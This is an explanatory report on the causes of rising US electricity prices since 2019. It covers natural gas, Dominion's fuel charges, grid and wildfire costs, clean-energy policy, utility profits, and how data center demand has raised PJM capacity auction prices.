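Most of the rise in power prices since 2019 is general inflation. The main causes beyond that are natural gas, spending on local wires and, in some states, storms, wildfires and clean-energy policy.

After inflation, the average price for all customers rose only about 0.4 cents per kWh between 2019 and 2025, but the change varied widely by state. Real prices rose more than 6 cents in California, more than 4 cents in Maine, and more than 2 cents in New York, New Jersey, Maryland and three New England states, Utility Dive reported from LBNL's data. Those data, which LBNL revised in July 2026, end with 2025, so the evidence on 2026 comes from fuel markets, individual states and utilities.

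### Natural gas

By 2020, gas plants made more than 40% of US electricity, and they usually set the price in wholesale markets. An efficient gas plant burns about 7 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas per MWh. When such a plant sets the price, a $1 increase in the price of gas per million Btu adds about $7 per MWh, or 0.7 cents per kWh, to the price of power. A vertically integrated utility that makes 40% of its power from gas would pass on only about 0.3 cents per kWh, because its other plants' costs would not change.

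Gas prices doubled between summer 2021 and summer 2022, and the average power price rose 10% in 2022, according to *Caught in the Current*, a Rhodium Group report by Donohoo-Vallett, King and colleagues. Gas then became cheap again, but Forrester and colleagues found that power plants paid 36% more for it in 2025 than at the low point in 2024.

Gas prices spiked again in the cold of January 2026. The benchmark gas price reached nearly $8.15 per million Btu on January 22, according to EIA's *Severe winter weather across large portions of the country* (2026), and Winter Storm Fern followed within days. The monthly average was $7.72, according to EIA's February outlook, as reported in Nelson's *Natural gas price forecast up on demand* (2026). That was 86% more than in January 2025, according to Utility Dive. The increase of about $3.57 per million Btu would add 2.5 cents to the cost of generating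 a kWh in an efficient gas plant.

EIA treated the spike as mostly temporary. It raised its forecast of the average gas price for 2026 from $3.46 to $4.31, which implies an average of about $4.00 for the other 11 months.

Household power prices were 9.5% higher in January 2026 than a year earlier. Little of that increase can have come from the spike in fuel prices, because most households pay for fuel months or years after their utility buys it.

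### How a cold January reaches a Virginia bill

Until about 2034, Dominion's customers in Virginia will be paying for fuel and power the company bought in January 2026. Dominion recovers such costs through a separate charge called the fuel factor, on which it earns no profit. Each July it sets a new rate to cover the next 12 months' forecast costs, plus any earlier costs it has not yet collected.

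In spring 2026, Dominion expected a $1.078 billion shortfall by the end of June, about $567 million of it from January, Cardinal News reported. Cold weather that month forced the utility to buy extra fuel and wholesale power when both cost the most. Collecting the whole shortfall within a year, along with the higher forecast costs, would have added $21.79 a month to the bill of a household using 1,000 kWh.

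Dominion instead proposed raising the charge by $7.97 in July and issuing bonds to cover most of the $922 million shortfall. Virginia's State Corporation Commission approved the bonds on September 29 (Locke, 2026, *Regulators approved Dominion Energy's plan to recover $1B in fuel costs*). Customers will repay them over seven years.

The table shows what a household using 1,000 kWh a month pays for fuel. The June figures come from Bacon's Rebellion, a Virginia opinion blog, and the July rate comes from Saller's newspaper column *Another Data-Center-Driven Rate Increase from Dominion* (2026). The bond charge comes from the commission's estimate of $258 per customer over seven years, made before the approval and reported in WVTF's *Dominion ratepayers on the hook again as give turns into take* (2026).

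| Monthly charge | June 2026 | July 2026 | Early 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel factor | $29.68 | $37.65 | $37.65 |
| Fuel debt from 2022–2023 | $2.91 | $2.91 | $2.91 |
| Fuel debt from 2025–2026 | none | none | about $3.07 |
| Total | $32.59 | $40.56 | about $43.63 |

The July increase did not include January's unpaid costs. The new rate covers $2.691 billion of forecast costs and $65.8 million left over from the 2024–2025 rate year, according to *Virginia regulators approve Dominion's fuel cost recovery, securitization* (Paullin, 2026). Costs from the storm will reach bills about a year after it hit.

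Paying the postponed part within a year would have cost $13.82 a month, or about $166 in total, compared with the $258 under the delay. WVTF put the one-year total at $252, or $21 a month, but Cardinal News's figures show that the $21 also included the increase for new fuel.

The shortfall had other causes besides the storm. Dominion's spending on fuel and purchased power rose from about $1.7 billion in 2020 to $4.4 billion in 2025, according to the commission's staff. Staff member Carol Myers testified that the company's forecasts had missed the rapid growth in electricity use, especially in Northern Virginia's data center cluster. Dominion also loses more when the market price jumps if it buys more of its power, and its imports rose from 20% of its electricity in 2020 to 40% in 2024, according to Saller.

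Dominion blamed the storm, gas prices and rising demand. Its vice president of regulatory affairs argued in testimony, quoted in Royal Examiner's *Dominion Asks SCC to Recover an Additional $922 Million for Fuel Costs*, that the best protection against market prices is the company's own and contracted power plants. Owning more plants would also give Dominion a larger rate base on which to earn a profit. IEEFA, a research institute that favors renewable energy, argued in *Dominion fuel cost securitizations obscure the real cost of gas generation* (2026) that the bonds hide how expensive gas power is. It would rather Dominion build renewables and batteries, which do not depend on gas prices.

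### Gas exports and the war in Iran

Exports connect the American gas market to higher prices abroad. On June 8, 2022, a fire closed the Freeport terminal in Texas, which had 17% of US capacity to export liquefied natural gas (LNG). The gas meant for export stayed in the country, and by July 4 the domestic price had fallen 40%. The size and timing of the drop suggest that exports had been keeping the price up, though other conditions may also have changed in those four weeks.

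Gas export capacity has grown by an average of 1.7 billion cubic feet a day each year since 2016. Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues expect it to grow by 4.3 billion a year through 2031, counting terminals that are under construction or permitted. They estimate that an expansion of roughly that size could raise domestic wholesale gas prices by up to 22% by 2035. With gas at $4 per million Btu, a 22% increase would add 88 cents, or about 0.6 cents per kWh at an efficient plant. This projection is for 2035 and does not show how much exports added to bills in 2026.

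The war in Iran began at the end of February 2026, too late to have caused January's spike. It disrupted gas shipments from Qatar, which raises foreign demand for American gas. But US export terminals have limited capacity, so a shortage abroad has a limited effect on American prices until more terminals open. Low wholesale power prices in the East and the middle of the country in August also suggest that the war had added little to mainland power costs by then.

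Hawaii is probably the exception. It burns oil for much of its power, and lower world oil prices gave its customers some relief in 2025. Oil rose in price after the war began, which would explain why Hawaii's power prices were rising faster than any other state's by August.

The war could also raise bills more slowly, by disrupting supply chains and pushing up the price of grid equipment.

### Wires, storms and wildfires

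Investor-owned utilities spent over $14 billion more a year on distribution in the latest data than in 2019, a 35% increase that implies annual spending of roughly $54 billion. If utilities earn a 7% return and depreciate the equipment over 40 years, one year of that spending costs customers about $5 billion in its first year, or 0.12 cents for every kWh sold nationwide. The next year's spending adds to that cost, partly offset by lower charges for older equipment as it loses book value.

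Utilities spend some of the money replacing old poles and transformers, and some preparing the grid for storms or new demand. Much of the increase in spending reflects higher prices. Wire, transformers, switchgear and wooden poles cost 50 to 152% more than in 2019, while consumer prices rose 29%. If the 35% increase is not adjusted for inflation, utilities may have bought no more equipment than before.

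Households pay most of this cost because large factories and data centers can bypass much of the local network. Many utilities also update their base rates only every three or four years, so several years of inflation can show up in a bill all at once.

Storms, wildfires and transmission have had larger effects in particular places. The table gives Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues' estimates.

| Place | Cost | Cents per kWh |
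|---|---|---|
| California's three large investor-owned utilities | Wildfire prevention and insurance, in 2025 rates | 3.3 to 5.0 |
| Central Maine Power | Storm repairs, in 2025 prices | 2.5 |
| Entergy Louisiana | Storm repairs, spread over 15 years | 1.2 |
| New England, California and PJM | Transmission, real increase since 2019 | 0.4 to 0.8 |

California's wildfire costs date from 2018, when equipment owned by the utility PG&E started the deadliest fire in the state's history. From 2019 to 2023 the three utilities spent $16 billion on measures such as burying lines and $11 billion on insurance, and regulators let them charge customers for it. Forrester and colleagues put the wildfire cost at more than 4 cents per kWh, within the range in the table. Wildfire costs account for about 40% of the increase in California's rates between 2019 and 2024, before adjusting for inflation. Other states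 are starting to spend too, and 12 western states now have laws that require or support wildfire plans, up from two in 2019.

Regulators decide how long customers keep paying for a storm. Duke Energy Florida spent about $1.1 billion after the hurricanes of 2024 and charged the average household $31 a month for a year. Entergy Louisiana is recovering $3.2 billion over 15 years, so its customers will still be paying in the late 2030s for the storms of 2021 and 2022.

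New transmission lines can lower bills by bringing in cheaper power. New England's transmission spending has done less to bring in cheaper power because utilities there have mostly replaced old lines, fixed local reliability problems and prepared for storms. Customers pay for a more reliable grid but still buy power from much the same plants.

### Clean-energy policy

Many states require utilities to get a certain share of their electricity from renewable sources. Utilities usually comply by buying certificates from wind and solar farms, and they pass the cost on to customers. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, a peer-reviewed Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study by Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, compared price trends across states. It linked these requirements to higher prices where new renewable power was costly, but found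 no such link for wind and solar built outside the requirements.

In Texas, for example, wind and solar power have grown without a binding mandate. Their share of the state's generation rose by more than 13 percentage points between 2019 and 2025, while the average power price fell 0.7 cents per kWh after inflation.

Renewable energy mandates cost more in the Northeast and Mid-Atlantic, which have weaker wind and sun, less available land and crowded transmission lines. But the price of renewable energy certificates overstates the net cost to customers, because without the mandates these states would have bought more gas power, which was especially expensive in 2021 and 2022.

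Rooftop solar raises other customers' prices by leaving them to cover more of the grid's fixed costs. Under net metering, a household with panels gets credit for the power it sends to the grid, often at the full retail price, so it pays less toward the wires it still uses. If a utility has $100 million in fixed costs and sells 1 billion kWh, those costs come to 10 cents per kWh. If rooftop panels cut its sales by 5%, the same costs come to about 10.5 cents per kWh.

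Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues cite an estimate that a 5-percentage-point rise in rooftop solar's share is associated with a 16% rise in retail rates. That is about three times what the lost sales could explain in this example. Generous credits may explain some of the difference, and so may reverse causation, since high rates give people a reason to install panels. The effect matters mainly in Maine and California, where net-metered solar grew by 12 and 8 percentage points of retail sales, respectively, between 2019 and 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 points elsewhere.

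Federal policy has raised some costs and lowered others. Tax credits for existing nuclear plants reduced generation costs in North Carolina in 2025. That year, the Energy Department ordered the Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open past its planned retirement, at an estimated cost to customers of $135 million. Keeping open every coal plant due to close before 2028 would cost $3 billion, which could raise prices by more than 1% across 11 states. Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues also expect the early end of wind and solar tax credits to raise household rates by 2 to 4% by 2035. They think most recent federal changes came too late to affect prices in 2025.

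### Rate requests and profits

Investor-owned utilities asked state commissions for $18 billion in rate increases in 2025, the most this century. Commissions usually approve about two-thirds of the dollars requested, which would be about $12 billion. That would add about 0.3 cents per kWh, or 2% of the average price, if it were spread over all the power sold in the country. The effect on these utilities' customers is larger, because the national total includes power sold by city-owned utilities and cooperatives.

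In its latest rate case, Dominion asked for $822 million more in 2026 and a further $346 million in 2027. The commission approved $565.7 million and $209.9 million, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Dominion customers to see rate increase* (2025). That was 66% of the total requested. The typical household's bill rose by $11.24 a month in 2026 and will rise by another $2.36 a month in 2027.

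Dominion had asked for a return on equity of 10.4%, and the commission allowed 9.8%. Return on equity is the profit rate on the shareholders' part of a utility's investment. The allowed rate costs customers about $6 million a year less, before taxes, for every $1 billion of shareholders' money than Dominion's request would have.

Consumer advocates argue that the way utilities are regulated drives up costs. Clean Virginia, a group that campaigns against utility money in politics, argues in *The Path to Affordable Power* (2026) that Dominion prefers expensive projects because its profit grows with its spending. The group also objects to the surcharges that let the company recover costs outside its regular rate reviews.

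In *New Dominion Rate Hikes Underscore Need for Reforms to Protect Virginia Families* (2026), Clean Virginia wrote that the average Dominion household bill rose from $90.59 in July 2007 to $149.92 in July 2025, "far outpacing inflation". Consumer prices rose about 55% over those 18 years, so the real increase was only about 7%. Clean Virginia has stronger evidence in the more recent and much steeper rise, when the average bill went up roughly 20% in a year, to more than $180.

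Dominion said its own costs had risen, citing the price of poles, wire and transformers, and it had not raised its base rates since 1992, according to Fluvanna Review's *Dominion energy bills to rise in 2026 after SCC ruling*. The increase also benefited shareholders. *Dominion sees $137M net income boost from rate increase* (DiGangi, 2026), an article on the company's third-quarter results, reports that it added $137 million to net income.

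Regulators have allowed utilities returns of around 9 to 10% for a decade, so rising profit rates can't explain much of the recent increase in prices. Some researchers still think the rate itself is too high and should be closer to 6 or 7%, which they consider the utilities' true cost of capital.

High returns may also encourage unnecessary building. One analysis that Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues cite found that each extra percentage point of allowed return leads utilities to invest 3 to 4% more. It estimated that excess returns and the extra investment together cost customers $3 billion to $10 billion a year, or 1 to 3% of investor-owned utilities' revenue. Lower returns would therefore reduce bills somewhat, even though profits did not cause most of the increase.

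### Why the causes can't simply be added up

In California, the estimated effects of wildfire costs and rooftop solar add up to more than the actual increase, even before counting transmission or ordinary work on local wires. Wildfire costs of 3.3 to 5.0 cents would account for half or more of the state's real increase of just over 6 cents. The rooftop solar estimate, applied to California's 8 points, would give a rise of about 26%, most of the state's 30% real increase. Some of the estimates may be too high, and other costs may have fallen, offsetting part of these effects.

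Two causes together can also raise costs by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a utility normally buys 100 MWh from the market at $40, for $4,000. New data centers raise its purchases to 150 MWh, and a storm doubles the price to $80, so it pays $12,000. The data centers alone would have added $2,000 and the storm alone $4,000. The remaining $2,000 exists only because both happened, so how to divide it between them is a matter of judgment. Dominion's January costs have this problem, which is why the company could emphasize the weather while the commission's staff emphasized demand.

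Data centers also contribute to several of the other causes. They compete with utilities for transformers. They also need gas power, and developers have announced projects with more than 23 gigawatts of on-site gas turbines and engines. A gas plant due to open in 2026 or 2027 cost around $1,000 to $1,400 per kilowatt, while one due in 2030 costs $2,000 to $2,500, mainly because turbine makers have a backlog of orders. At the middle of those ranges, a 500-megawatt plant would cost about $1.1 billion instead of $600 million, even if the utility built it only to serve homes.

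Delays in charging customers for a utility's costs make it even harder to match a bill with its causes. A Dominion customer's July 2026 bill included part of the cost of gas bought after Russia invaded Ukraine, but not the unpaid costs of the storm six months earlier. Comparing this year's bills with this year's data center construction would miss both the earlier gas costs and the storm costs still to be billed.

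These problems may be why two prominent reviews reach similar conclusions but don't rank the causes for the whole country. In *What's behind your eye-popping power bill?*, published in February by the climate news site Grist, Sadasivam and Aldern (2026) wrote that the cause depends on where people live but is "probably not data centers (yet)". They noted that the average household energy bill rose about 30% between 2021 and 2025, roughly in line with inflation, while prices in California and the Northeast rose much faster.

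Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues also reject the idea of a single national cause. They say gas is among the largest influences on year-to-year price changes and distribution spending is a major driver, while transmission is important mainly in certain regions. They doubt that utility profits were a primary cause. They make an exception for PJM, which Grist's headline conclusion does not, because they think expected data center demand there has raised capacity prices that customers are already paying.

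Official explanations for higher bills often go no further than "wholesale costs". In Pennsylvania, the price utilities charge households for supply was on course to average 15% more in 2026 than in 2025, according to the Pennsylvania Independent Fiscal Office's *Pennsylvania Electricity Update* (2026). The office attributed recent increases largely to higher wholesale energy costs, and also to distribution upgrades. Gas prices, cold weather and data center demand can all raise wholesale costs, and this explanation does not show how much each contributed.

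## How has data center demand raised capacity prices on the PJM grid?

Data center demand has raised capacity prices on the PJM grid by growing faster than companies can build power plants. Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that audits PJM's markets, attributes $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the cost of the last four capacity auctions to data centers. Most of that cost comes from data centers that PJM expected to open later, some of which may never open.

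Plant closures and new auction rules also raised prices. Based on the monitor's figures, the latest auction would have cost more than four times as much as the one for 2024/25 even without any data centers.

### How PJM sets the price

PJM buys capacity for a year that runs from June to May, normally about three years ahead. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026) explains the process. Staff at New Jersey's utility regulator wrote the report, which the state legislature ordered.

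PJM starts by forecasting the year's highest demand. Its models use past demand, weather and economic growth. PJM then adds the demand that utilities expect from large new customers, mostly data centers. For 2028/29, the forecast was about 166 gigawatts (GW).

PJM then adds a reserve, because power plants break down and demand can exceed the forecast. It simulates 40,300 years of weather, demand and breakdowns to find the reserve that would leave the grid short of power about one day in ten years. For 2028/29, that reserve was 20%.

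No plant is certain to run when the grid needs it most, so PJM counts each one at less than its full size. It rates each type of plant by how much it helps when supply is tight. In the 2027/28 auction, for example, an eight-hour battery counted for 70% of its size. The ratings for 2028/29 average about 78%, which gives the amount PJM needs, known as the reliability requirement:

*166 GW × 1.20 × 78.3% = 156 GW of rated capacity*

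Most households never see wholesale prices and can't choose how much reliability to buy, so PJM chooses for them with a demand curve, which sets the price it will pay for each amount of capacity. The price is at its maximum if PJM can get 99% of the requirement or less. It falls to half the maximum at 101.5% and to zero at 106%.

Owners then offer their plants at the lowest price they would accept. As in the energy market, PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every accepted plant the same price. It stops when the offers meet the demand curve. At $325 per megawatt-day, a plant with 500 megawatts (MW) of rated capacity earns about $59 million a year, whether its owner asked for $325 or $50, in addition to what it earns from selling power.

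Supporters of a single price argue that it encourages owners to offer at cost, since a low offer does not reduce what they earn. Critics say that a price high enough to attract new plants also goes to old ones that would have stayed open for less. If PJM instead paid each owner its own asking price, owners would have a reason to guess the highest accepted price and ask for that.

### Why a few gigawatts can multiply the price

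Suppose PJM needs 100 GW of rated capacity and will pay at most $500 per megawatt-day. Owners offer 104.5 GW, all at less than $80. PJM's demand curve falls from $250 at 101.5 GW to zero at 106 GW, so the price at 104.5 GW is $83. Then data centers add 3 GW to the requirement, and later another 3 GW, and no one builds a new plant.

| Requirement | Capacity bought | Price per megawatt-day | Cost for the year |
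|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GW | 104.5 GW | $83 | $3.2 billion |
| 103 GW | 104.5 GW | $254 | $9.7 billion |
| 106 GW | 104.5 GW | $500 | $19.1 billion |

When the requirement rises by 6%, the cost becomes six times as high, although PJM gets no more capacity. If owners had offered 112 GW at the same low prices, the price would have stayed below $80 in all three cases. Data centers that would cost other customers very little during a surplus can therefore cost them a great deal without one.

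Data center load had a similar effect on PJM's capacity auction for 2026/27. Lahvis and colleagues cite the market monitor's estimates that it raised the auction's cost by 82.1% but the amount of capacity bought by only 0.7%.

### Auction results since 2024/25

The prices and total costs in the table come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The data center figures come from the July edition of Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) and begin with the 2025/26 auction. None of the dollar figures are adjusted for inflation.

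| Year | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost | Reserve bought (target) | Data center load in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% (17.7%) | no figure |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% (17.8%) | 7.9 GW |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | $16.1 billion | 18.9% (18.6%) | 12.0 GW |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | $16.4 billion | 14.9% (20.0%) | 17.1 GW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | $16.4 billion | 14.7% (20.0%) | 21.5 GW |

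Prices jumped most in the July 2024 auction, which covered the year that began in June 2025. They were even higher in two areas where power lines limit imports, at $466.35 around Baltimore and $444.26 in Dominion's territory.

Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, then agreed with PJM to limit prices in the next two auctions to between about $175 and $325. PJM later extended the limits to the auctions for 2028/29 and 2029/30. It plans to hold the 2029/30 auction in December 2026, according to OPIS's *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time* (2026).

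The small drop from $333.44 to $325 came from a change in a benchmark plant's rating and does not mean that supply improved. PJM set the cap at $256.75 for each megawatt of the plant's full size, then divided by its rating. The ratings of 78%, 77% and 79% account for the whole difference between prices in the three capped auctions.

### The July 2026 auction

In July 2026, PJM could not buy enough capacity for 2028/29, even at the maximum price. It accepted 138.3 GW of the 139.6 GW on offer, and most of the rest was available only in winter. Utilities that arrange their own capacity outside the auction added 10.9 GW. The total of 149.2 GW was 6.8 GW below the requirement.

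PJM says it may still be able to meet demand despite the shortfall, but the grid would run with smaller reserves and more risk. The previous auction fell short by 6.5 GW, which PJM attributed to a surge in data center load and "the realities of global supply chain friction".

New plants and upgrades to old ones contributed 0.5 GW in the latest auction, down from 0.8 GW in the one before. Rated supply rose by 3.4 GW, mostly because PJM raised existing plants' ratings and more of the owners required to make offers did so. Measured by the full size of the plants, offers grew by 0.5 GW. Coal plants offered 3.5 GW less than before, mainly because some are due to close.

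PJM's forecast of peak demand rose by 1.4 GW between its last two capacity auctions, while the data center load in that forecast rose by 4.4 GW. PJM must therefore have cut its forecast for all other demand by about 3 GW. For the previous auction, the forecast peak had risen by 5.3 GW (Langbein, 2025, *27/28 BRA Results*) and data center load by 5.1 GW.

PJM also simulated the July 2026 auction without price limits. The simulated price was $554.72 across most of the region and $776.69 in northern Illinois, and the total cost was $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion. The extra $13.3 billion would have bought only 77 MW more capacity, about 0.06% of total capacity.

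The cap thus saved customers a great deal of money in that auction with almost no loss of capacity. Utility Dive, citing the monitor's analyses, reported that the cap had saved another $3.2 billion in the auction for 2026/27 and $9.9 billion in the auction for 2027/28. However, the simulation uses the offers that owners actually made, and PJM notes that owners might have made different offers without a cap. The simulation also excludes any plants that companies might have started to build because they expected higher prices.

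### How much the monitor attributes to data centers

Monitoring Analytics estimates the effect of data centers by rerunning each auction without their load. It removes that load from PJM's forecast, which lowers the capacity requirement and moves the demand curve, then calculates a new price using the original offers. It attributes the difference in total cost to data centers.

Monitoring Analytics is independent of PJM's management and of the businesses that trade in PJM's markets, according to its *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). It answers to FERC, and PJM's board administers its contract. However, it advocates a policy of having PJM buy capacity for data centers in a separate auction.

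The table shows the monitor's results. The amounts for the first three auctions are calculated from percentages that Lahvis and colleagues cite. Monitoring Analytics released the figures for the latest auction in July 2026, ahead of its full report.

| Year | Actual cost | Cost without data centers | Due to data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $14.7 billion | $5.4 billion | $9.3 billion | 64% |
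| 2026/27 | $16.1 billion | $8.8 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | $16.4 billion | $9.9 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | $16.4 billion | $10.1 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |
| Total | $63.6 billion | $34.2 billion | $29.4 billion | 46% |

The share due to data centers fell from 64% to 38% even though their forecast load almost tripled. Much of this drop came from the price limits. The cap kept the actual cost from rising with demand, and the floor limited how far the cost could fall in the monitor's rerun without data centers. At the 2026/27 floor of $177.24, the capacity in that rerun would have cost about $8.6 billion, close to the $8.8 billion in the table.

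Without the price cap, data center load would have raised the cost of the 2026/27 auction by 278% and the next one by 283%, and would have accounted for nearly three-quarters of the cost of each. The 38% in the latest auction is therefore a poor measure of how much data centers contribute to the shortage.

Customers have not yet paid most of this money. The price from the July 2026 auction takes effect in June 2028, so it did not affect bills in 2026. From January to July 2026, customers paid prices from the auctions for 2025/26 and 2026/27. In those months, data center load added $10.48 per MWh to the wholesale cost of power through capacity prices, or 9.0% of the total, according to the August edition of Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). The effect on a household's bill depends on how its utility or supplier buys power.

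### Existing data centers and expected ones

Much of the cost comes from data centers that did not exist when PJM held the auctions. In the December 2025 auction for 2027/28, the monitor attributed $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion data center cost to facilities not yet built, Utility Dive reported. Over the first three auctions in the table, expected data centers accounted for $21.3 billion of the $23.1 billion total for existing and expected data centers.

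The $1.8 billion figure for existing data centers depends on the order in which the monitor removes load. It first removes the expected load while leaving the existing load in place, which gives the $21.3 billion figure. By then the price has already dropped a long way, sometimes close to the floor, so removing the existing load as well lowers it little further. If the monitor removed the existing load first, its effect would probably look larger, so $1.8 billion is not necessarily all that existing data centers cost other customers.

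The auctions have come to depend much more on how much power PJM expects data centers to use. The monitor reports that, for 2025/26, the past demand data in PJM's models already included 3.3 GW of data center load, and PJM added 4.7 GW. For 2028/29, the data included 5.0 GW and PJM added 16.4 GW.

### How much of the cost falls on other customers

Other customers will pay only part of the $6.3 billion that data centers added to the 2028/29 capacity bill, because data centers pay for capacity too. If all the expected data centers open, they will make up about 13% of peak demand. If PJM's capacity charges are split in proportion to peak demand, data centers will then pay about $2.1 billion of the $16.4 billion total. Everyone else will pay $14.3 billion, about $4 billion more than the $10.1 billion they would pay if there were no data centers. If few of the expected data centers open, other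 customers will pay a larger part of the bill.

PJM also points out that the $16.4 billion is not the total customers will pay. Some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts with them, which protects their customers from the auction price. When the auction price is high, for example, Dominion's own plants also earn more.

The monitor's auction figures exclude any effect of data centers on energy prices or transmission costs. Joseph Bowring, president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data centers have raised both.

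### Other reasons capacity prices rose

Capacity would have become much more expensive even without data centers. When the monitor reran the 2025/26 auction without them, the total cost was $5.4 billion, more than double the $2.2 billion of the year before. *PJM capacity prices reach historic highs* (2024), published by the consultancy Charles River Associates soon after the auction, attributed the jump in prices to a tighter balance of supply and demand and to rule changes.

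The total installed capacity of PJM's power plants fell by 5 GW between the auctions for 2024/25 and 2025/26, which suggests that companies closed plants faster than they built them.

PJM also changed how it rates plants' capacity for 2025/26, partly because many gas plants had failed in a winter storm in December 2022. With plants counted at full size, owners offered 17 GW more capacity than the year before, mainly because Dominion had rejoined the auction. With plants counted at their ratings, they offered 13 GW less. PJM also restated its requirement in the new ratings, so the 13 GW drop does not measure lost supply. Still, changes this large make it hard to compare the price with those of earlier years.

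Other rules had kept some plants out of the auction. PJM pays certain plants to stay open after their owners want to close them, and it began to include 1.6 GW of these plants in the auction for 2026/27 (Langbein, 2025, *2026/2027 BRA auction results*). It also began to require existing wind, solar and hydroelectric plants to make offers in that auction. Both changes added supply and should have lowered the price, but the price still reached its cap.

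The monitor tested many of these causes in a series of reports on the 2025/26 auction, including Monitoring Analytics' *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part B* (2024) and *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part F* (2025). Part F applied the later price limits to that auction. PJM (2024) objected that the monitor had ignored its own earlier advice. PJM calculated that if it had adopted changes the monitor recommended less than a year before, instead of the new ratings, the price would have reached the maximum everywhere in the region.

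Part of an increase may occur only because two causes coincide, as with Dominion's January fuel costs. Measuring each cause by removing it alone counts that part twice. In the earlier example, PJM needs 100 GW, owners offer 104.5 GW and the price is $83. If data centers add 3 GW to the requirement and new ratings remove 3 GW of supply, the price rises by $417 to the $500 maximum. Without the data centers, the price would be $250, so they appear to be responsible for $250 of the increase. Without the new ratings, the price would be $254, so the ratings appear to be responsible for $246. These amounts total $496, which is more than the whole $417 increase.

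The same objection applies to the monitor's 46%, which estimates how much customers would have saved without data centers. A similar test could also attribute a large share to plant ratings or closures. The effects in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's federally funded summary overlap in the same way.

In the E3 study that CloudHQ paid for, Bertolacini and colleagues attribute about half of one year's price increase to growth in demand. The monitor's 64% for 2025/26 is higher, but the two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the monitor's is a share of the total cost rather than of the increase.

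Some critics place most of the blame on PJM. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) spent six months rebuilding the model that PJM uses to set its reserve. Their paper, *Full of Cold Air*, estimates that errors in the model cost the region's residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own model of the power grid. E3, which PJM hired to review the reserve model in 2025, found things to improve but judged it generally reasonable.

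Even if Boswall and colleagues are right, their $12 billion may overlap with the amount the monitor attributes to data centers, because a reserve that is too large raises the price most when demand has already used up the spare supply.

### Would there have been more power plants?

The monitor's reruns assume that, without data centers, owners would have offered the same plants at the same prices. But lower prices might have led some owners to close plants, leaving less supply and a higher price than in the rerun. In that case, the monitor attributed too much to data centers.

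This is most plausible for 2025/26, when the average price in the rerun works out at about $110 per megawatt-day. The monitor estimates that in 2025 it cost about $149 per megawatt-day to keep an efficient gas plant open and $130 for a simpler gas turbine. Many plants could cover the difference by selling power, but perhaps not all. However, the auction was held less than a year before the start of the year it covered, which limited how many plants could close in time. In the later auctions, the price floor was above both costs.

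The higher prices caused by data centers can't have led to many new power plants yet, because companies have hardly had time to respond. Gas projects in PJM have taken an average of 7.4 years to get from application to a grid connection agreement, according to a study that Lahvis and colleagues cite, while a data center can open in two or three years. PJM has since reformed the process, and 811 projects totaling about 220 GW applied in the first round. Many will probably never open, and those that do will face local permitting delays and a shortage of gas turbines.

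The auction schedule made this worse. PJM held the latest auction about 23 months before the year it covers, because disputes over the rules had delayed a series of auctions. Almost no one can plan and build a large power plant in that time. PJM expects to return to its normal three-year lead with the May 2027 auction.

It is less clear whether removing the price cap would bring more plants in the long run. The Brattle Group, a consultancy that PJM hired, estimated that a new gas plant would need anywhere from under $200 to over $500 per megawatt-day from the auction, on top of what it earns from selling power. The cap of $325 falls within that range. But the auction guarantees a price for only one year, and a plant lasts for decades. Investors who expect prices to drop again would want far more at the start, between $633 and $3,040 by Brattle's estimate.

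Greene and Willey (2026), who both work with the Atlantic Council, a think tank, similarly argue in *The capacity market crisis is a design problem, not a verdict on competition* that PJM has come to depend too much on short-term prices. Julia Hoos of the research firm Aurora Energy also thinks the system fails to attract new capacity. Howland (2026), in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*, quotes her warning of "an intervention doom loop". Each new intervention gives investors another reason to doubt what future prices will be.

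### How reliable are the forecasts?

PJM relies on utilities to tell it about new data centers. Each July it asks them which large customers they expect, then reviews the answers during the fall and publishes its forecast in January (PJM, 2026). Utilities have a reason to forecast high demand, since they profit from what they build. A developer may also ask several utilities to connect the same data center before choosing a site.

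In October 2025 the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's utility customers, objected that utilities had asked PJM to add 32 GW of data centers for 2028. It said this was about as much growth as recent forecasts expected for the whole country. At its estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt, the data centers would cost about $960 billion to build.

PJM's January 2026 forecast, which it used for the July auction, included 16.4 GW of added data center load, about half of what utilities had asked for. Even that may be too much. An opinion piece in RTO Insider argued that most of the data centers now asking utilities for power may never get it, and that forecasts of their demand had probably already cost customers billions of dollars.

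PJM's forecasts of added large loads have had mixed accuracy so far. Lahvis and colleagues report that at the summer peak of 2025, actual demand was 14% above the forecast in northern Illinois and 12% above it in Dominion's territory, but 12% below it for New Jersey's largest utility and 2% below it for American Electric Power. In three other areas, none of the expected large loads appeared. The forecasts were therefore too low in two areas with many data centers, but one summer is weak evidence about demand in 2028, when PJM expects far more of it to come from data centers that do not yet exist.

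PJM has since tightened its rules. A large new customer now counts as firm only if it has made a financial commitment and has an agreement for service, construction or long-term supply. PJM can leave customers that don't meet both conditions out of the forecasts it uses for auctions. State regulators can also comment on what their utilities submit.

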